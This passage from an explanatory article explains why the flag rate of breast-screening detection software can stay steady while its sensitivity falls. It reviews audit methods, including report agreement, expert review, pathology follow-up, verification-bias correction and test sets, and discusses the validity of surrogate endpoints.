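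In practice, the baseline is also an estimate, which makes a fall in sensitivity harder to detect. Suppose DeepHealth's product had the flag rate and accuracy in this example, and its sensitivity fell to 50% everywhere halfway through the year. A comparison of the two half-years, with about 152,000 examinations each, would have detected the fall only about 58% of the time.

DeepHealth's published measures of stability are too coarse to rule out such a fall. The expected change of 0.24 points is well within the 1.5-point range of the monthly rates. Onieva and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon distance between the first and second six months, which was 0.0153, 0.00935 and 0.00808 for the three thresholds, and describe these values as very close to zero. If the distance compares the overall suspicious share in each half-year, a move from 10.48% to 10.24% would give a distance of only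 about 0.003, smaller than all three.

The calculation also assumes that specificity stays exactly the same. If it falls from 90% to 89.76%, the extra false positives cancel the entire drop in the flag rate, and the problem stays hidden however many examinations are included.

The fall is so hard to see mainly because prevalence is low. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same loss of sensitivity would lower the flag rate from 26% to 18%, and about 240 cases would be enough to detect it. The monitor would at least raise an alarm, although the identifiability problem would remain because a fall in prevalence could have the same effect.

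### Errors that offset each other

If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% and specificity falls from 90.0% to 89.9%, the flag rate stays the same. In 100,000 examinations, the software misses 120 more cancers and wrongly flags 120 more healthy women. Both declines can easily occur together. Noisier images, for example, could make cancers stand out less and some healthy tissue look more suspicious.

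The flag rate can look steady even if the errors don't balance exactly. With no change in specificity, losing those 120 detections would lower the rate by only 0.12 percentage points, which ordinary variation between months can hide.

The Norwegian comparison of Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 shows how weakly the flag rate follows sensitivity in real data. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the 737 screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older version. This substantial improvement amounted to 47 cancers, only 0.04% of the 117,709 examinations. The share of examinations with the top score rose by 0.55 percentage points, and about 93% of that rise came from women without a cancer diagnosis. An equal loss of sensitivity would be just as hard to notice in the flag rate.

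The older version gave the top score of 10 to 90 of 200 interval cancers, and the newer version gave it to 89. But the newer version downgraded 24 of those 90 and raised 23 others to 10. Both radiologists had read 20 of the 24 downgraded cases as normal, so a high score from the software might have been the only warning at the time of screening.

### Marks in the wrong place

A marker rate does not depend on where the marks are. Suppose a software update reverses left and right when it draws marks on the image. The number of marks, the flag rate and every case-level accuracy figure stay the same, but a mark for a cancer in the left breast now appears on the right.

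Less extreme location errors are common. In the British data from Google's study, Kelly and colleagues report that the AI flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It pointed to the correct breast in 88.0% of these cases, but to the precise lesion in only 58.1%. The AI flagged a similar share of the women whose cancer was found at the next screening round, and 53.1% of those flags were on the precise lesion.

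Some of the remaining flags could have been useful, since a radiologist who looks again at the correct breast might notice the cancer. Others were probably correct only by luck. If the share on the precise lesion fell from 58% to 30%, the flag rate and the case-level sensitivity might both stay the same.

### One kind of cancer in place of another

Detection software can be much better at detecting some cancers than others. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer*, tested Lunit's INSIGHT DBT on screening examinations from Emory Healthcare in the United States. Lunit helped fund the study and employs some of the researchers. At the commercial threshold, the software flagged 73% of the 1,368 cancers that screening had detected. It flagged 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones,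 which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Among examinations with a cancer diagnosis, it flagged 85% of those with a visible mass and 66% of those with calcifications.

In the published accuracy analysis, the software flagged 12,514 of 163,344 examinations (7.66%), including 248 with non-invasive cancer. If it had stopped detecting non-invasive cancers altogether, the flag rate would have been 7.51%. A drop in specificity of only 0.15 percentage points would have brought it back to 7.66%.

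An update can also lead the software to detect some types of cancer in place of others, as the Norwegian data suggest. Of the 45 invasive screen-detected cancers of known grade that gained the top score with the new Transpara version, 9 were grade 3, the most aggressive. Of the 10 that lost the top score, 6 were grade 3. These numbers are too small to show that the update made the software worse at finding aggressive cancers, and the new version found more cancers overall. But a count of detected cancers doesn't distinguish between types, so a manufacturer could easily overlook such a change.

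Counting marks separately by lesion type helps a little. Transpara, for example, reports calcification groups and soft-tissue regions separately, so its manufacturer could track a marker rate for each and notice if marks on calcifications fell by half while marks on soft tissue rose. But most marks of both types are false positives, so the manufacturer would still miss a loss of true detections within either type.

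### Patient groups that cancel out

An average can also stay the same while the rates in different groups of patients change. Suppose that half the women at a hospital are under 60, and that the software flags 10% of each age group. If the rate falls to 7% in the younger women and rises to 13% in the older women, the overall rate is still 10%. Calculating each group's rate separately would reveal the change, but would also produce more charts and more false alarms.

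Even separate flag rates for each group can miss a difference in sensitivity. In the Emory data, the software had a false-positive rate that rounded to 7% in both Black and White patients, but it flagged 71% of cancers in Black patients and 77% in White patients. Since false positives make up most of the flags, the two groups had nearly the same flag rate. Brown-Mulry and colleagues report that performance did not differ significantly by race. A simple test on the two rounded sensitivities suggests that the gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but the study compared many subgroups, so some gaps of this size are to be expected.

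The evidence is stronger for breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and the software was significantly worse overall at separating cancers from healthy breasts in women with fairly dense breasts than in the other groups. In women with the densest breasts, it flagged only 62% of cancers, although this figure comes from 51 cases. The false-positive rate was again 7%. If more women with dense breasts began attending, average sensitivity could fall with hardly any change in the flag rate.

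### Why manufacturers reset thresholds

In all these examples, the rate happens to stay steady, but a manufacturer can also keep it steady by adjusting the threshold whenever the rate moves. There can be good reasons to do this, as the Scottish mammography upgrade showed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) covered 498 systems, most of those in the British screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings varied between systems and changed over time. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but retuning every product by hand after every change would be a lot of work.

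*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) tested an algorithm on images from three types of device and found that using a separate threshold for each type reduced the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third while improving screening performance. The study was retrospective, so it could check the effect on cancer detection. A manufacturer that adjusts the threshold before any diagnoses arrive can only check that the flag rate has returned to normal.

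### Unsupervised prediction alignment

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, automated this adjustment. The team included researchers from Kheiron, the maker of Mia. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, leaves the threshold where it is and changes the scores instead. It needs no diagnoses from the new scanner and works in three steps:

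1. Collect the software's scores on a reference set, such as the validation data, and on recent images from the new scanner. For each set, calculate the share of images at or below every score.
2. Match the two sets by rank. A score that exceeds 90% of the new images corresponds to the score that exceeds 90% of the reference images. Straight lines fill the gaps between the matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner with this table, then apply the original threshold.

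If *F*ₙₑᵥ and *F*ᵣₑ𝒻 are the shares at or below a given score in the new and reference sets, the conversion is

aligned score = *F*ᵣₑ𝒻⁻¹(*F*ₙₑᵥ(original score)).

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.25 and 10% of reference images score above it. On the new scanner, 22% of images score above 0.25, but only 10% score above 0.40. Alignment converts 0.40 to 0.25, so the software again flags 10%. Alignment doesn't change the order of the images, so the area under the ROC curve on that scanner stays the same.

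The researchers tested the method on a neural network they had trained on British mammograms. They set its threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from Hologic scanners, then ran it on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. On all three, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially, and alignment largely restored it. The table below shows Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones.

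| Scanner | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index improved greatly on the Giotto scanner but hardly changed on the other two, where alignment traded some sensitivity for specificity or the reverse. That trade is still useful if the manufacturer has promised a certain balance, but it did not make the software better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The Giotto result is harder to interpret because all of those images came from Hungary. The scanner and the population changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from each.

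In further simulations, the method updated its conversion table for each scanner every week, using the previous two weeks of images. It kept sensitivity and specificity balanced as a hospital gradually introduced a new scanner. When the researchers sharpened all images from a certain week onwards to imitate a software update, the balance changed at once, but the method quickly restored it. The method worked well with as few as 250 examinations from a new scanner.

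Roschewitz and colleagues state two conditions for using the method. Disease prevalence must be roughly the same in both sets of images, and the software must separate diseased from healthy cases about as well on the new scanner as on the old one. Without diagnoses, the manufacturer can't fully verify either condition. The researchers advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

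### When the patients have changed

Suppose prevalence rises from 0.6% to 3%, perhaps because the hospital starts to invite women at higher risk, while the software's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%. The flag rate should rise from 10.48% to 12.4%, because there are more cancers to flag. Alignment corrects the rise as if it were an error, bringing the rate back to 10.48% and removing 1,920 flags per 100,000 examinations.

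The number of cancers among these flags depends on how the scores are distributed. A simple model assumes that the scores of women with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. In this model, alignment discards about 67 true detections, which lowers sensitivity from 90% to 87.8%, and removes about 1,850 false positives. Some hospitals might accept that exchange, but nobody has decided to make it, and the monitor shows a normal flag rate.

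Many more true detections are lost when the patients differ more from the screening population. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the software should flag 26,000 of 100,000 people, including 18,000 who have it. If alignment to a screening population allows only 10,480 flags, the software must miss at least 7,520 of those 18,000 people, however well it ranks them.

A reviewer raised this risk in the journal's *Peer Review File*, asking how an automated procedure would avoid correcting shifts it was not designed for. The researchers replied that hospitals should also monitor the patients and the input images. They suggested waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. If the new prevalence is known, the manufacturer can instead choose reference cases with the same prevalence. These precautions are sensible, but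 they require information beyond the scores.

### What resetting removes from the record

Alignment forces the flag rate to match the reference rate, so a match is no longer evidence that the software is working. Even if the new scores were random numbers, the aligned flag rate would be normal.

Less extreme faults are more worrying because radiologists may not notice them. In the model with two bell curves, suppose a fault halves the distance between the curves, so cancers look much more like healthy tissue. Once the threshold is reset to restore the usual flag rate of 10.48%, the software detects only about 51% of cancers. Resetting the threshold by hand has the same effect if the flag rate is the only guide.

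A manufacturer can preserve this evidence by keeping the original scores and calculating the rate that the old threshold would have produced. Kelly and colleagues did this in Google's trial. After the team changed the thresholds, their weekly charts also showed the results that the initial thresholds would have given. This was particularly important because the whole trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to establish precisely how the new thresholds affected sensitivity.

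The size of the correction is also worth recording. In an experiment added during peer review, Roschewitz and colleagues changed the prevalence in a set of tissue images but not how the images were made. The more the prevalence changed, the more alignment altered the scores. A large correction is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not reveal the cause.

The researchers do not propose replacing regular audits with alignment. They also note that a manufacturer would need an agreement with regulators before letting an approved device adjust itself in this way.

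### Faults that the rate does show

The flag rate is still useful because many real faults affect the scores of healthy women as well as those with cancer, and healthy women make up more than 99% of a screening population. Such faults can change the rate substantially, as in Scotland, where the software upgrade roughly tripled it.

In the same model with two bell curves, a fault that lowers every score by the same amount until sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% also raises specificity to about 98% and cuts the flag rate from 10.5% to 2.5%. A site with 1,000 examinations a month would get about six flags a week instead of about 24, so it could recognise the problem within a week or two. If specificity slips slightly instead of rising, the same loss of sensitivity leaves the flag rate at 10.5%.

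Some experimental evidence also supports monitoring the output. In Badea and colleagues' tests on blurred and otherwise altered chest X-rays, three measures based on the models' outputs predicted the growth in probability errors better than simple guesses from the average damage or the severity of the alteration. Because such alterations affect images of healthy and diseased patients alike, the experiment provides less evidence about faults that mainly affect the appearance of disease, such as a loss of the fine detail that makes small calcifications visible.

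Even a fault that affects every image can go unnoticed if it develops slowly and the monitor compares each month only with the one before. A fall from 10.5% to 2.5% over two years is about 0.33 percentage points a month, less than the month-to-month standard deviation at one of DeepHealth's thresholds. The monitor needs to compare the original, unaligned scores with a fixed baseline to measure the whole fall.

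## Checking whether the marks are right

To learn whether the software still finds disease, someone has to compare its marks with evidence about the patients, because the flag rate doesn't show this, whether it changes or stays steady. The earliest evidence is usually the least reliable.

| Evidence | Usual delay | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist's report | Hours to days | Software that extracts findings from reports | A lesion that both missed counts as a correct negative |
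| Expert review of the images | Days to weeks | Specialists' time for every case | Experts disagree, and none can see a cancer that the image does not show |
| Pathology | Days to weeks after a biopsy | Linking hospital records | Only patients whom a doctor chose to investigate have a result |
| Follow-up, including interval cancers | One to three years or more | Linking records across hospitals and cancer registries | Some cancers grew after the examination, and some patients move away |

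### Agreement with the radiologist's report

Hospitals can't calculate sensitivity or specificity in real time, so Brady and colleagues accept agreement with the radiologist's final report as a proxy for accuracy. This works for findings that radiologists also report, but not for a risk score, which can only be checked against later outcomes.

The American College of Radiology (2024) launched a national registry, Assess-AI, that makes this comparison across hospitals. It holds the software's output, the radiologist's final result and data about the examination. According to the college's *Assess-AI* page, participants can compare their figures with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. If agreement falls at one hospital but not at others with the same product, the cause is probably local. The benchmarks may still be based on little data, since only four health systems were fully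 live when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*.

Treating the reader as the standard can make better software look worse. Kelly and colleagues followed British women for 39 months after screening. The first reader had recalled 43.7% of those who turned out to have cancer, or 7.54 per 1,000 women screened, which implies about 17.3 cancers per 1,000. With a specificity of 95.2%, the reader also recalled about 47 healthy women per 1,000. Software that flagged all 17.3 women with cancer and nobody else would match only 7.5 of the reader's 55 recalls. Its apparent sensitivity would be 14%, and more than half of its flags would count as false positives. No real software could do this, because some of the cancers were probably invisible at screening, but the same distortion affects smaller improvements.

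Useless software can also look good. If it flagged nobody, it would agree with the first reader on about 94.5% of women, because readers recall so few. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Software that flags nobody has a kappa of zero.

Extracting findings from reports adds another source of error. Assess-AI uses a large language model for this step, according to The ICE Community's summary of a paper on the registry. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 chest X-ray reports describe a pneumothorax, and that the extraction software recognises 98% of them but also mislabels 1% of the others. It will label 197 reports as positive, 99 of them wrongly. Detection software that agreed with the radiologist in every case would flag only 98 of those 197 cases, so its sensitivity would appear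 to be about 50%.

The Royal College of Radiologists considers such labels good enough for detecting change if the hospital applies the same method throughout, but recommends manual review for calculating sensitivity or specificity. Awais and Rehman point out that report-reading tools are sensitive to local templates and to how radiologists express uncertainty, so even with a constant method, a new template alone could lower the agreement rate and cause a false alarm.

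### What rising agreement means

Radiologists may agree with marks simply because they have seen them. Luis and colleagues looked for this effect in their FAMOS study. At each of two NHS trusts, four readers reviewed 180 chest X-rays over three months, in ten sessions of 18. They saw the software's output and chose to accept or reject it. Accepting meant agreeing with every finding, so a product that reports more findings gives readers more reasons to reject the output.

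Agreement at the first site started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second site, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session (*p* = 0.020), which raises agreement from about 70% to just over 80% in the published model. The difference between the two trends, calculated using their published standard errors, is only just significant at the 5% level. None of the eight readers crossed the limits of an individual control chart. At the second site, one reader's agreement drifted upwards and another's downwards.

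The study's abstract describes the rise as suggesting "evolving automation bias". The discussion of results is more cautious, and concedes that without a reference standard the design cannot separate automation bias from justified trust. An example makes the difficulty clear. Suppose the software is right in 80% of cases, and readers at first accept 75% of its correct results and 50% of its wrong ones. Total agreement is 70%. Two quite different changes would raise it to 82%:

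| | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Readers learn when to trust the software | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Readers stop noticing its errors | 77.5% | 100% | 82% |

Working conditions could also explain the difference between the sites. Readers at the second site were senior trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical duties and on-call work, while the first site's experienced radiographers had dedicated time. The researchers also did not balance the sessions by difficulty.

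A hospital could separate the two explanations by mixing in cases with known diagnoses, including some that the software gets wrong, and tracking how often readers reject the errors. It could also ask readers to record an opinion on a sample of cases before the marks appear.

### Clicks and corrections in routine use

Some hospitals record whether radiologists agree with an algorithm's results as part of their ordinary work. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it developed. The 17 algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, and most of them outline organs or process images rather than detect lesions. For four of them, radiologists can click to accept a result, send it for rework or reject it.

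These clicks are not always judgements of accuracy. In one week, the count for a body-composition algorithm rose far above its control limit because a new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm had also clicked on the body-composition results. Radiologists can also use a result without clicking on it.

Corrections are more informative. For three algorithms, Mayo keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, and the difference from the original outline measures the error. This takes little extra work because the specialists have to make the corrections anyway. A detection product could save similar data if radiologists deleted false marks and added missing ones, though the data would still omit any lesion that nobody noticed.

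The clearest problems that Cook and colleagues report were failures to run. Weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero, in one case because the description of an MRI series had changed and the images no longer matched the routing rule. Another algorithm, which outlines blood vessels, often failed on large, thin-slice images from new CT scanners. Without its output, specialists typically needed 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19. Counting runs and failures reveals such problems quickly, but it doesn't reveal wrong results from an algorithm that runs normally.

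Manufacturers of detection products often rely on a similar reject button. In a discussion at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, reported by Carey (2026) in *ECR*, the consultant Sergey Morozov stressed that somebody must check what radiologists reject. Hugh Harvey said that a whole department disagreeing with the software points to a fault in the software, while a single outlier may point to a problem with that radiologist. He estimated that users see discrepancies in up to 5–10% of reports. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users of another mammography product in Moscow disagreed with it in 20.8% of 8,406 responses. Neither figure is an error rate, because the radiologist may be wrong when the two disagree.

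### Expert review

Expert review helps to settle such disagreements, but it is expensive. *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, by Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, describes the largest published example, a programme in Moscow. Some of the researchers work for the product's developer, Third Opinion Platform. Sites produced more than 6,000 examinations a month during testing, so one expert graded the software's output on a random 80 per month at the start, at the end and after updates. The average score for locating and interpreting findings rose from 54% to 80%.

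An agreement rate of 70% in 80 cases has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a sample of that size can detect a large change like this one but not a modest decline. The expert could also see the algorithm's output while grading it, so their opinion was not independent of it.

Once the software was in routine use, the programme automatically compared the software's risk category for every examination with the radiologist's. Over nine months and 547,909 mammograms, critical discrepancies averaged 0.08%, or roughly 440 cases, and an expert reviewed all of them. On average, the expert agreed with the software in 32.2% of these cases and with the radiologist in 49.9%.

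The 49.9% is weak evidence of how often two readers agree in general, although Vasilev and colleagues treat it as a sign of ordinary variation between readers. It covers only cases where the software and the radiologist had already disagreed, which are likely to be unusually difficult. The 0.08% is also a poor measure of the error rate, because radiologists in the programme worked as second readers after the software, and the comparison could not reveal a cancer that both had missed.

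### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists proposes a similar combination of reports and expert review for software that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The hospital first audits the software in shadow mode, in which clinicians can't see its results, so that their reports are independent of it. The hospital then repeats the audit in live use.

In the simple version, reviewers check every X-ray the software flagged. This gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, but doesn't find cases the software missed. In the fuller version, language-processing software or a keyword search finds reports that mention a pneumothorax, and experts review the cases where the report and the software's result differ. The hospital also calculates an enhanced detection rate, the number of confirmed cases that only the software found divided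 by all confirmed cases.

The protocol counts a case as a true negative when the report and the software are both negative, so shared misses disappear. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax:

| | In the report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 72 | 8 |
| Software did not flag it | 13 | 7 |

Experts confirm the 8 cases that only the software found and the 13 that it missed, which brings the number of known cases to 93. Another seven patients have the disease but are counted as healthy because nobody detected it. The software's sensitivity therefore appears to be 80/93, or 86%, when it is really 80/100, or 80%. The enhanced detection rate is 8/93, or 8.6%.

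A statistical estimate can partly fill this gap. If the software and the radiologist missed cases independently, the expected number of shared misses would be 13 × 8 / 72, or about 1.4. The true number is usually higher, as it is here, because a faint pneumothorax is hard for both to see. The estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

As an example trigger for a targeted review, the College suggests a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits. This rise could easily be due to chance if each audit has 100 cases (*p* ≈ 0.12), but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if each has 500.

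The College's list of questions for suppliers covers how they investigate false positives and false negatives that customers report, whether they revalidate the product after updates or when new scanners arrive, and which British data they have used for validation since deployment. The answers can show that a supplier has no process for checking accuracy, but they are not themselves evidence that the marks are right.

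### Pathology and follow-up

Pathology is much stronger evidence than another reader's opinion, and for patients who have a biopsy it arrives within weeks. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, 2022) used routine records of recalls and screen-detected cancers to monitor a product at six screening units in Germany over nine months. Such records give a cancer detection rate and a positive predictive value, but not the number of cancers that everyone missed.

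A trial run in Birmingham had the same limit. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently for eight months alongside ordinary double reading. The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. The researchers reviewed the women whom Mia, the readers or both had flagged for recall. In their abstract, they mention no review of the women whom neither had flagged.

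Follow-up finds many of these missed cancers. In the Scottish mammography study, Mia flagged 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Adding the 138 interval cancers, of which it flagged 47, lowers the figure to 324 of 441, or 73%. Only the reference standard differs between the two figures. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* also counted cancers found at the next screening round, two years later.

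The lower figure reflects both the software's mistakes and the fact that some interval cancers grow so quickly that they were not visible, or not even present, at screening. A manufacturer that uses follow-up to detect deterioration should therefore use the same follow-up period and the same definition of cancer for each comparison.

By the time follow-up is complete, hospitals may have moved to a new version of the algorithm. The manufacturer can still use the old diagnoses by running the new version on the stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* took this approach. This method tests the new version, but not on images from the hospitals' newest scanners or patients.

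### Patients nobody investigated

Doctors investigate flagged patients far more often than unflagged ones. An audit that includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis therefore has verification bias, which overstates sensitivity and usually understates specificity.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The software flags 80 of them and 920 healthy patients. Doctors investigate 90% of the flagged patients but only a random 5% of the others:

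| | All patients | Investigated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 80 | 72 |
| Diseased and not flagged | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy and flagged | 920 | 828 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 8,980 | 449 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 99% |
| Specificity | 91% | 35% |

The usual correction divides each count by the share of patients in that group who were investigated. The 72 detected cases become 72/0.9 = 80, and the one missed case becomes 1/0.05 = 20, which gives the true sensitivity of 80%. This estimate is unstable, though, because each missed case in the sample counts as 20. If the sample had happened to include two missed cases, the estimated sensitivity would have been 67%.

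The correction also assumes that the investigated patients resemble the others with the same software result, but doctors don't choose whom to investigate at random. If they investigated the 450 unflagged patients with the most worrying symptoms and found 10 of the 20 missed cases, the correction would turn those 10 into 200 and put sensitivity at 29%. An auditor can reduce this error by correcting separately for patients with and without symptoms, or within other recorded risk groups, but this can't account for reasons for investigating that nobody recorded.

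Biopsying a random sample of unflagged patients would avoid the problem, but no hospital would biopsy healthy-looking breasts for an audit. The practical substitute is to have experts review a random sample, then link the patients' records a few years later.

### Why small random audits find so little

Missed cancers are so rare in screening that a random audit needs to be very large. With separate thresholds for the two scanner software versions, Mia left 39,548 Scottish examinations unflagged, and 26 of them had screen-detected cancers. A random 1,000 of these examinations would contain 0.66 such cancers on average. The chance that they contain none is

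e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.52,

so about half of such audits would find nothing. If the software missed twice as many cancers, 27% still would.

Finding no cancers in a sample of 1,000 unflagged examinations is therefore weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 at 95% confidence. Across all 39,548 unflagged examinations, that would be about 119 missed cancers. Since Mia flagged 277 cancers, its sensitivity could be as low as 70%.

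The hospital would need to sample about 4,600 unflagged examinations to have a 95% chance of including at least one missed cancer. Detecting a doubling of the miss rate would take about 14,000 examinations, assuming an 80% chance of detection, a 5% false-alarm rate and a well-established baseline. Few single sites could afford expert review on that scale.

Linking the sample to later diagnoses helps the audit find more unflagged cancers. Mia also did not flag 91 interval cancers, which brings the total number of unflagged cancers to 117, or about 3 per 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then include at least one in about 95% of audits, but the hospital would have to wait for the interval cancers to appear.

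### Sampling high-risk cases more heavily

An audit can find more missed cancers by concentrating on the unflagged cases most likely to contain them, such as those with scores just below the threshold and those that a radiologist recalled. Awais and Rehman suggest sampling disagreements, radiologists' overrides and known safety incidents, since reviewing every case in full is unrealistic. Such a sample is good for finding errors, but by itself it can't show how common they are.

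To estimate the total number of missed cancers, the auditor has to sample every risk group and weight the results. If a group contains *N* examinations, and a random sample of *n* of them contains *m* missed cancers, the group contributes *N* × *m* / *n* to the estimate. The auditor then adds up the contributions from all the groups.

For example, suppose 40,000 unflagged examinations contain 26 missed cancers. A high-risk group of 2,000 contains 20 of them, and the remaining 38,000 examinations contain 6. The hospital can afford to review 1,000:

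| Sample | Missed cancers in the sample, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.65 | 32 |
| 800 high-risk, 200 others | 8.0 | 34 |
| 300 high-risk, 700 others | 3.1 | 21 |

The second sample contains by far the most cancers, but it estimates the total slightly less precisely than the random sample does. Each cancer among the 200 other cases would count as 190 in the estimate, so the result depends mostly on chance. The third sample is a better compromise, and matching its precision with random sampling would take more than twice as many cases. Even so, its standard deviation of 21 is large compared with the true total of 26. A manufacturer would have to pool results from several audits or hospitals to get a useful figure.

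Flagged cases take less effort to check. About 4.7% of the Scottish examinations that Mia flagged had a screen-detected cancer, so a random sample of 400 flagged examinations would include about 19 with cancer. That sample would estimate the positive predictive value to within about two percentage points.

A workable audit could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a period in which the software version, threshold and scanner software did not change.
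2. Draw random samples from the flagged cases and from each risk group of unflagged cases, and record how many cases each group contains.
3. Mix the samples and give them to two experts who see neither the software's marks nor the original report. Ask a third to settle disagreements.
4. Reveal the marks and check whether they lie on the lesions that the experts found.
5. Add pathology results where they exist, weight the counts and report a margin of error.
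6. Search the records again after the next screening round for cancers that the experts also missed.

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every product at least once a year. An annual audit could catch a large loss of sensitivity, but confirming a small loss might require pooling several years of results.

### Test sets with known diagnoses

When the software changes, a test set is a quicker check because the diagnoses are already known. Human readers in British breast screening must take part in PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme in which they interpret test sets, each with mammograms from 60 patients. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, which Lunit funded, tested software on ten of these sets and compared it with people who had read the same 600 cases between 2012 and 2023.

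A British comparison of two versions of Lunit's Insight MMG also used ten PERFORMS sets. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer version had a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.2%, compared with 83.2% and 79.0% for human readers. The test could have revealed a serious fault in the update before it was used on any patient.

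The results don't carry over directly to ordinary screening. PERFORMS sets contain many cancers and difficult cases, and readers who expect cancers may recall more women than they would at work. In Kelly and colleagues' study of British screening services, first readers had a specificity of 95%, compared with 79% in the test.

The Moscow programme shows the use and the limits of repeated testing. Vasilev and colleagues tested the software seven times on 100 women, half of whom had cancer. It failed the first two tests with accuracies of 77% and 74%, below the minimum of 80%. Accuracy fell from 85% in the fifth test to 81% in the sixth, about 12% below the developer's claim. The programme allowed a gap of at most 10%. Accuracy rose to 90% in the seventh test.

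With about 50 cancers, the test is too small to measure modest changes in sensitivity. The rise from 84% in the first test to 88% in the last is about two more cancers detected, and the margin of error on the final figure runs from 78% to 98%. The researchers also chose the threshold from the same test results, which tends to make accuracy look better than it is. When the same set is reused, a developer who adjusts the product after every test may also gradually fit it to those cases.

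A fixed set of old test images can't reveal a problem with a new scanner. A hospital can keep the old cases to check software updates and add recent ones with confirmed diagnoses to check its current scanners.

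## Whether correct marks help patients

A mark can lie exactly on a cancer and still make no difference to the patient. The radiologist may have seen the cancer already or may dismiss the mark, and even a patient whose X-ray is read sooner may wait just as long for the next scan. Three questions therefore need separate answers:

- Stability: does the software behave as it did before?
- Correctness: do its marks lie on disease?
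- Benefit: are patients better off because the hospital uses it?

The marker rate measures only how stable the software's output is, and audits and follow-up are used to check whether its marks are correct. To find out whether the software benefits patients, researchers have to compare patients whose care involved it with similar patients whose care did not, ideally in a randomised trial.

### What makes a surrogate endpoint valid

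Correlation with the outcome that matters is not enough to make a measure a valid surrogate endpoint. The best-known warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which American researchers ran in the late 1980s. Doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

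In the trial, patients took these drugs or a placebo after a test period in which a drug had suppressed their extra beats. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs reduced extra beats, the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

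In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. In plain words, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, the criterion is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both. The heart drugs fail the criterion because they raised the risk of death in a way that the number of extra beats did not reflect.

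A single trial can rarely prove that a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion, so statisticians also look across many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. Even a surrogate that passes this test for one class of treatments may fail for a new treatment that works differently.

### Where the marker rate fails

In the first comparison, the treatment is reading with detection software and the alternative is reading without it. The comparison group has no marks and therefore no marker rate. The hospital could run the software in that group without showing readers the marks, but then both groups would have about the same rate whether or not the marks helped anyone. Because the treatment does not affect the marker rate, the rate fails as a surrogate before the main criterion applies.

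The marker rate is better suited to comparing working software with deteriorated software, because deterioration can change the rate. For this comparison, Prentice's criterion requires patients to do equally well with any two versions that have the same rate. The marker rate fails here because the number of marks does not show how many are correct. In the screening example, a flag rate of 10.48% was compatible with 540 detected cancers or with only 63.

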